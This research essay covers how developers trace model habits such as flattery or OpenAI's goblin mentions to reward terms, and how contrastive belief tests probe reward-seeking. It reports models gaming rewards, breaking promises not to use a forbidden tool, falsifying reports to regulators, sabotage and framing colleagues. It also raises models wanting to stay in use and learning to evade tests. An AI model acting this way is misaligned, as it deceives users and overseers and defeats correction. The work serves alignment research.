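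These prices leave out finding examples of the behavior, which activation and gradient scores need but a judge doesn't. To get their 150 examples, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from the models before and after DPO. Another model then rated all 3.2 million responses for toxicity. The \$500 judge rated about 757,000 responses, so rating 3.2 million at the same price per response would cost about \$2,100. On this rough estimate, the examples cost many times more than the activation scores, and the judge was the cheapest method overall. An investigator who already has examples from user complaints would avoid most of this expense.

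The retraining checks also take extra compute. Xiao and Aranguri report results for 40 retrained models, and they say they tested only one behavior because each retraining required a full DPO run.

For RL rollouts, storing the records is the bigger problem. Each compressed LESS gradient contains 8,192 numbers and takes up about 33 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Gradients for all of OLMo 2's preference pairs would take up 12 gigabytes per checkpoint. The table gives storage estimates for a run like R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts, assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout and a checkpoint every 200 steps.

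| Record | Terabytes |
|---|---|
| Compressed gradients, one per rollout | 0.17 |
| Tokens and their probabilities | 0.43 |
| 52 checkpoints, weights only | 70 |
| 52 checkpoints with optimizer state | 490 |
| Uncompressed gradients, one per rollout | 7.1 million |

The uncompressed gradients are too large to keep. The compressed ones are small, but they don't replace the checkpoints, because the investigator also needs the gradient of the target behavior at each stage of training. Someone who learns about the behavior months later can calculate that gradient only from a saved model. Storing the 490 terabytes at \$20 per terabyte per month would cost about \$10,000 a month, which is small next to the \$202,000 cost of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. But the developer has to decide before training starts to save all of this, along with the separate reward scores.

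### Cheaper substitutes for a full run

Several shortcuts reduce the cost of a retraining study, but the evidence that their results apply to the full run ranges from fairly good to nonexistent.

Using a smaller model saves the most compute. One run of the 8-billion-parameter agent above takes less than 1% of R1's GPU-hours. DeepSeek experimented with a model of about 30 billion parameters before scaling up to R1. The evidence is mixed on whether findings about behavior in small models carry over to larger ones. The harmful compliance in OLMo 2 appeared at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, but Xiao and Aranguri retrained only the smaller model, so it is not known whether removing the same pairs would fix the larger one. In Rombach and colleagues' flowchart experiments, the effect of a penalty differed between two models. An investigator could run the ablation on two or three small models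 of different sizes and trust the result more if the effect was similar in each.

Shorter runs have better support, but only for performance. Khatri and colleagues predicted the final accuracy of their 100,000-GPU-hour run from its earlier part, using an S-shaped curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve's plateau usually appears too late for most researchers to observe it, and also tests a simpler rule:

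$$R(C) = R_0 + B \log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

$R(C)$ is performance after compute $C$, $R_0$ is performance at a reference amount $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain for each unit increase in the logarithm. Each doubling of compute therefore adds the same amount to performance. Both curves fit the observed part of training very well. Their predictions up to twice the observed compute were highly reliable in math, but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Extrapolating by a factor of two would only halve the cost of training.

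Habits don't always develop smoothly during training. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run of 10,400 steps, the word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. An ablation stopped halfway would have missed most of the increase.

LoRA adapters work well for identifying training data that may have caused a behavior. Xiao and Aranguri computed LESS scores with an adapter, and removing the pairs it ranked highest reduced harmful compliance after full DPO training. It is much less clear that an adapter can substitute for the training run itself, since the subliminal learning that Nief and colleagues studied disappeared with full fine-tuning. Before relying on an adapter, an investigator should check that it reproduces the behavior at about the original rate. Even if it does, the behavior could have a different cause in the adapter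 than in the original run.

Branching from a late checkpoint avoids repeating the training before it, but no experiment in the earlier sections compared a late branch with a full run.

Removing terms in groups avoids this problem, because every run is still a full run of the original model. If exactly one of ten terms causes a habit, the investigator can remove five at once. If the habit fades, the cause is among those five; otherwise it is among the others. Repeated halving finds the term in at most four rounds, so the study needs five arms instead of eleven. With five seeds, the R1-sized study would cost about \$2 million instead of \$4.5 million.

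The search saves fewer runs when it has to be reliable, because an error in any round sends it into the wrong half. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a search that must detect it four times succeeds only 41% of the time. Raising the chance per round to 95% raises the search's success rate to 81%. For BehaviorTrace, this requires 104 seeds instead of 63, so the search takes 520 runs, compared with 693 without it. Redundant terms can also make the search fail. If two judges both reward flattery and land in different halves, removing either half leaves the flattery in place.

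A training pipeline sometimes already divides rewards into groups. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, trains specialists on their own rewards and then distills them into a single student. An investigator could first measure the habit in each specialist, which requires no training. If only one shows it, there may be only two or three rewards to test. Retraining that specialist without one of them and repeating the distillation would test whether that reward caused the habit, and the other specialists could stay as they are. This test would miss a habit that appears only when the student combines what several specialists taught it.

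### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's report on why its models kept mentioning goblins is the most detailed public account of a developer tracing a habit in its own frontier models. OpenAI used production statistics, reward scores and training records instead of ablations.

OpenAI began looking into GPT-5.1's verbal tics in November 2025, after the model's launch, because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of both had risen, with "gremlin" up 52%, but the use of "goblin" did not seem alarming at the time.

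The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so its rate was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. This figure comes from deployment, so it combines the effects of training, the users who chose Nerdy, and Nerdy's system prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt explains part of the quirkiness. Giving the same prompt to a checkpoint from before the reward was introduced would have shown how much it explains.

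The audit of RL outputs, which OpenAI ran with its coding agent, Codex, found that the Nerdy reward favored creature words in 76.2% of datasets. This percentage doesn't show how large the preference was. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with the reward favoring creature words in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favor or disfavor creature words in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favor them in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time.

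The audit also doesn't show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in stored outputs and scoring them again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of overall playfulness, and would take very little compute. OpenAI's post doesn't describe such a test.

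The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose almost in parallel without that prompt. OpenAI inferred that the style had transferred, which is reasonable, but a second influence acting on all prompts could produce the same pattern.

The evidence for the proposed feedback loop from rewarded rollouts to later SFT data is OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's SFT data. The search found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

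| Claim | What OpenAI measured | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward increased the habit under the Nerdy prompt | The reward favored creature outputs, and mentions rose during training | Training without the reward |
| The habit spread to other prompts | Mentions rose in parallel without the Nerdy prompt | Testing the same retrained model without the prompt |
| Reused rollouts passed it to later models | Creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | Training on the same data with those examples replaced |

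GPT-5.5 is the hardest case to interpret because its habit of mentioning creatures could have come from the Nerdy reward, the SFT data or both. Its creature mentions increased without the Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy system prompt can't explain the habit in deployment. The reward still might, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and the post doesn't say whether that training included the reward.

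The drop in GPT-5.4's creature mentions in March doesn't help trace the behavior to its rewards. OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the Nerdy personality, which changed the prompts the model received. If the model had then mentioned goblins to former Nerdy users at the same rate as to everyone else, goblin mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds with no change to the model's weights.

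As a stopgap for GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query," according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The article presents the reward and the feedback loop as established causes, which the measurements don't fully support.

Four versions of the training run would separate the two causes: one with both the reward and the creature examples, one with neither, one with only the reward, and one with only the examples. With five seeds per version, this would take 20 runs and cost \$1.6 million at R1's price. Each model would also have to generate many responses, because the word is rare. If one response in a thousand mentions a goblin, measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 380,000 responses per model, although a text search can grade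 them.

OpenAI had little reason to pay for this, since it could drop both the reward and the examples without losing much. There would be more reason to pay for it if a habit came from the main correctness reward, because acting on a mistaken diagnosis could make the model less capable.

### Investigations at other developers

DeepSeek attributes one problem in R1's development to biases in a reward model. During training on the helpfulness reward, the reward score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell. This divergence shows some kind of reward hacking, but it doesn't identify the bias or show that the model would have kept its programming ability without that reward. DeepSeek did use retraining to test the language-consistency reward, but only on a smaller model. OpenAI's explanations of GPT-4o's sycophancy and of the goblins are not supported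 by a retraining test.

The newer DeepSeek-V4 models each have three reasoning modes, which DeepSeek trained with different length penalties. The modes also had different context windows during training, so a difference in their habits could come from either setting.

Cursor says it trained Composer 2.5 for communication style and for how much effort to spend on a task, and that existing benchmarks measure these poorly. A developer in that position would need to build a test for the behavior before running a useful ablation.

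Anthropic's Kaplan warns that flawed RL environments can directly teach agents to chase scores or behave in misaligned ways, IT之家 reports. His warning is general and isn't accompanied by a retraining experiment showing which environment taught which behavior. The same article gives automated misalignment scores from recent system cards, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. These scores can't be traced to a reward because the models differ in size and much else, and Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the trend. He also proposes placing external auditors inside AI companies. If they had access to stored rollouts, separate reward scores and checkpoints, they could run the cheaper tests and ask for a retraining run when the answer mattered enough.

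## From a cause in training to a claim about motives

Suppose a developer removes a reward term based on user ratings, retrains with enough seeds, and finds that the model no longer flatters people. The experiment shows that the term caused the flattery, but not why the original model flattered people. The model may have complimented people out of habit, with no further aim. It may have been trying to please users, believing that they wanted praise. Or it may have been seeking a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its responses, having learned that the grader favors praise.

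Removing the reward term for compliments could end the flattery in all three cases. Without it, the habit would not form, a model that tries to please users would get no evidence that they like praise, and a score-seeking model would gain nothing from flattery. But the score-seeking model would still seek a high score, and it may exploit the next flaw in the reward. OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on a reward based on user feedback, an explanation that is compatible with any of the three cases.

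### Setting the grader against the user

The simplest test is for a user to write "please skip the compliments." A strong habit should partly survive the request, while a model that wants to please users should comply. A score-seeking model should comply too, though, because graders usually reward following instructions. To separate score-seeking from a wish to please, an investigator has to make the grader and the users want different things. In an idealized version, two copies of the model acquire opposite beliefs:

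| Explanation | Copy 1: users want praise, grader rewards bluntness | Copy 2: users want bluntness, grader rewards praise |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Flatters | Flatters |
| Wish to please users | Flatters | Is blunt |
| Score-seeking | Is blunt | Flatters |

A real model may have a mixture of motives, so the investigator would compare how often each copy flatters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* introduces this kind of test and applies it to coding style and honesty. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of the researchers agrees that the test could also measure sycophancy, but says they have not explored other uses much.

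In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos that treat the belief as fact. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. A score-seeking model can look loyal to users. One model reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

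Changing a single belief isn't enough to identify a motive either, because the model may change other beliefs to fit. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it the belief that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like praise may infer that users like it too.

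The main experiments used three choices in Python code that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law preferred. They never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy the behavior. For a style $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

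Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers the opposite. The second term is the same rate with the preferences swapped. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other authority's, and a pure habit would produce no gap. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds before averaging over styles, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

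To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version, along with the original model's lean toward the grader. The result is still a concern for anyone adapting the test to flattery, because the test could misclassify a wish to please users as score-seeking.

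### Results on o3 and on reward hackers

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader over every other authority grew during RL, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

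A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Belief trained into the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
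| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, which would make sense if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also produced a small gap early and a large one late.

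This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward. The evidence about the cause is weaker because it comes from one RL run, and the researchers removed no reward term, so they can't tell which rewards produced the tendency. A small gap would also have been hard to interpret, because the method needed extensive adjustment to work reliably and models don't always recall the documents during a task.

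They came closer to a training experiment when they tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. They compared these models with the originals, not with models given equally long RL on tasks they couldn't hack, so some of the rise may come from RL on code in general.

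A developer could combine the two kinds of experiment by running the contrastive test on both arms of a leave-one-term-out study. If removing the user-ratings term reduced both the flattery and the gap, the term had probably helped teach score-seeking. If the flattery disappeared but the gap stayed large, the model would be score-seeking with or without the term, which had only made flattery the way to score. With five seeds per arm, this would require 20 extra fine-tuned copies, which should take far less compute than the RL runs.

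### The same reward under a different prompt

Researchers can also learn about motives by changing the training prompts while keeping the reward the same. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's production RL that the models could cheat on. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to cheat became misaligned on all the tests, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

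In some of Anthropic's runs, the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the prompt substantially reduced the broader misalignment. A habit of hacking can't explain the sabotage by itself, since the models learned to hack with or without the prompt. The likely explanation is that a model that hacks with permission is following instructions, while one that hacks without permission is learning to act against what its developers want.

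Supervised fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison, because the prompts can change while the responses stay the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Gemma model on math problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the response praised and confirmed it. The trained model then also agreed with users who were wrong. Adding a statement to the training prompts that the user was correct generally reduced this. Instructions to praise the user made the model less effusive later, but mostly didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. This suggests that the flattery consisted of at least two habits, praise and agreement, which different prompts suppressed. The effect also depended on small differences in wording, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

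Context matters because an update directly changes the probability of a response to the prompt used in training, and any effect on other prompts depends on generalization. If the prompt asks for the behavior, the model learns less about doing it unasked. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more bad behavior before training tended to be better at preventing it afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time during training with a prompt that described the loophole, but almost never when the description was removed.

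Two rollouts with the same text and the same reward can therefore teach a model different things. An investigator who searches rollouts by keyword or sorts them by reward will treat them as equivalent. A gradient-based attribution score can in principle distinguish them, but only if the developer has stored the full prompt, including any system prompt, with each rollout.

### Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result

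Two groups ran similar experiments on open-weight models and found much less misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models. Yudelson and Ivanov used gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, and let the models discover the hacks themselves.

| Study | How models learned about the hacks | Broad misalignment | Effect of framing |
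|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Synthetic documents or prompts | Strong and consistent | Permission to hack reduced it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Synthetic documents or prompts | Inconsistent | Unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Exploration during RL | Essentially none | Forbidding hacks had no effect on it |

Golechha and colleagues tested the effect of framing by training a separate 7-billion-parameter Olmo model under each of six prompts, which ranged from one that asked for hacks to one that called them misaligned. All six models learned to hack. Because each prompt had only one run, the differences in misalignment between the models are hard to interpret.

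Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite of inoculation, with prompts that called hacking profoundly unsafe. The model briefly obeyed, then went back to hacking, and never mentioned the warning in the transcripts they read. But they added these prompts to a model that already hacked and trained it for only about 50 more steps, so the result doesn't show what the warning would have done if used from the start of training.

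The synthetic documents are another possible cause of the misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that training on documents about reward hacking raised misalignment in two of their four models before any RL. Anthropic had not seen this increase. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents may lead a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. Rewarding the hacks would then strengthen the whole character. If so, the effect of a reward depends on both the prompt and what the model read about the rewarded behavior earlier in training.

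### Rewards for harmless behavior

The misbehavior that training causes doesn't have to resemble the behavior it rewarded. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that RL with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers made reasoning models increasingly misaligned as training went on. The effect was much larger in models without safety training than in safety-trained ones, so the same reward can affect different starting models differently.

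Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reported that RL can amplify emergent misalignment even when it rewards something harmless, rather than a fault such as inaccurate answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) adds that the effect reached open-weight models in their work only after a short round of SFT, because the rewarded behavior had been too rare for RL to reinforce (a cold-start problem). The SFT examples and the reward would then be joint causes, like a synergistic pair of reward terms, and removing either might prevent the misalignment.

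Supervised training has produced similar results. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4.1 learned to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on standard tests. *School of Reward Hacks* trained models to game the scoring of small tasks such as writing poems, and GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship.

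In these cases too, the model learns something that its training examples don't show. A leave-one-term-out run could still identify such a reward as the cause, but nobody could work out the model's new aims from what the reward scored.

### How much a known cause narrows the possible motives

Knowing the cause rules out some motives. Whatever drove the flattery must have produced high-scoring responses on the prompts where the reward term applied, so it is unlikely to have been an aim that would have led to blunt responses there. How far a behavior spreads is also evidence about its motive. The goblin habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt, which is evidence against a rule as narrow as "mention goblins when playing Nerdy." Experiments that change the training prompt narrow the possible motives further, because they can separate a behavior from its broader consequences.

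The remaining motives all fit the training data, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several that would be hard to tell apart. A model might want a high reward for the whole episode, or might care only about the reward that follows its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models, both motives lead to the same behavior. A third model might want to remain in use, and flatter people because flattery has kept it in use. Removing the user-ratings term could stop all three from flattering. They would behave differently in situations that training never covered, such as a chance to raise their current reward at the risk of being replaced.

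Researchers can disagree about motives even when they study similar models. Højmark and colleagues interpreted the large gaps in Redwood's reward hackers as a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models to hack, concluded that theirs had learned a set of tricks but had only a slight drive to use them. In one test, a file containing the reward function was available and easy to exploit, but the models often didn't look for it. Both interpretations could be right, since a model needs no extra effort to use the quotation marks a grader is known to like but has to search for a hidden reward function.

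Models trained with the same recipe can also behave differently in new situations. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the synthetic documents, then trained it with two seeds. Both versions learned to hack, but their rates of misaligned behavior on a test called Frame Colleague were 65% and 39%. Even a complete account of the rewards would be the same for both models.

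Standard tests may not reveal the difference either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code showed no such increase. A developer who removes the cause of a behavior and then tests only ordinary prompts could miss a similar effect, so the tests should include prompts that resemble the original training context.

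The causal evidence is most useful for choosing such tests. If a user-ratings term caused the flattery, the developer knows which grader to describe in a contrastive test and which kinds of prompts to vary. But the causal evidence can't replace the tests. Redwood Research also warns against training a model to pass them. A score-seeking model might learn to distrust the test, or training might favor a motive that is harder to detect. Developers therefore need to keep some of these tests out of training.
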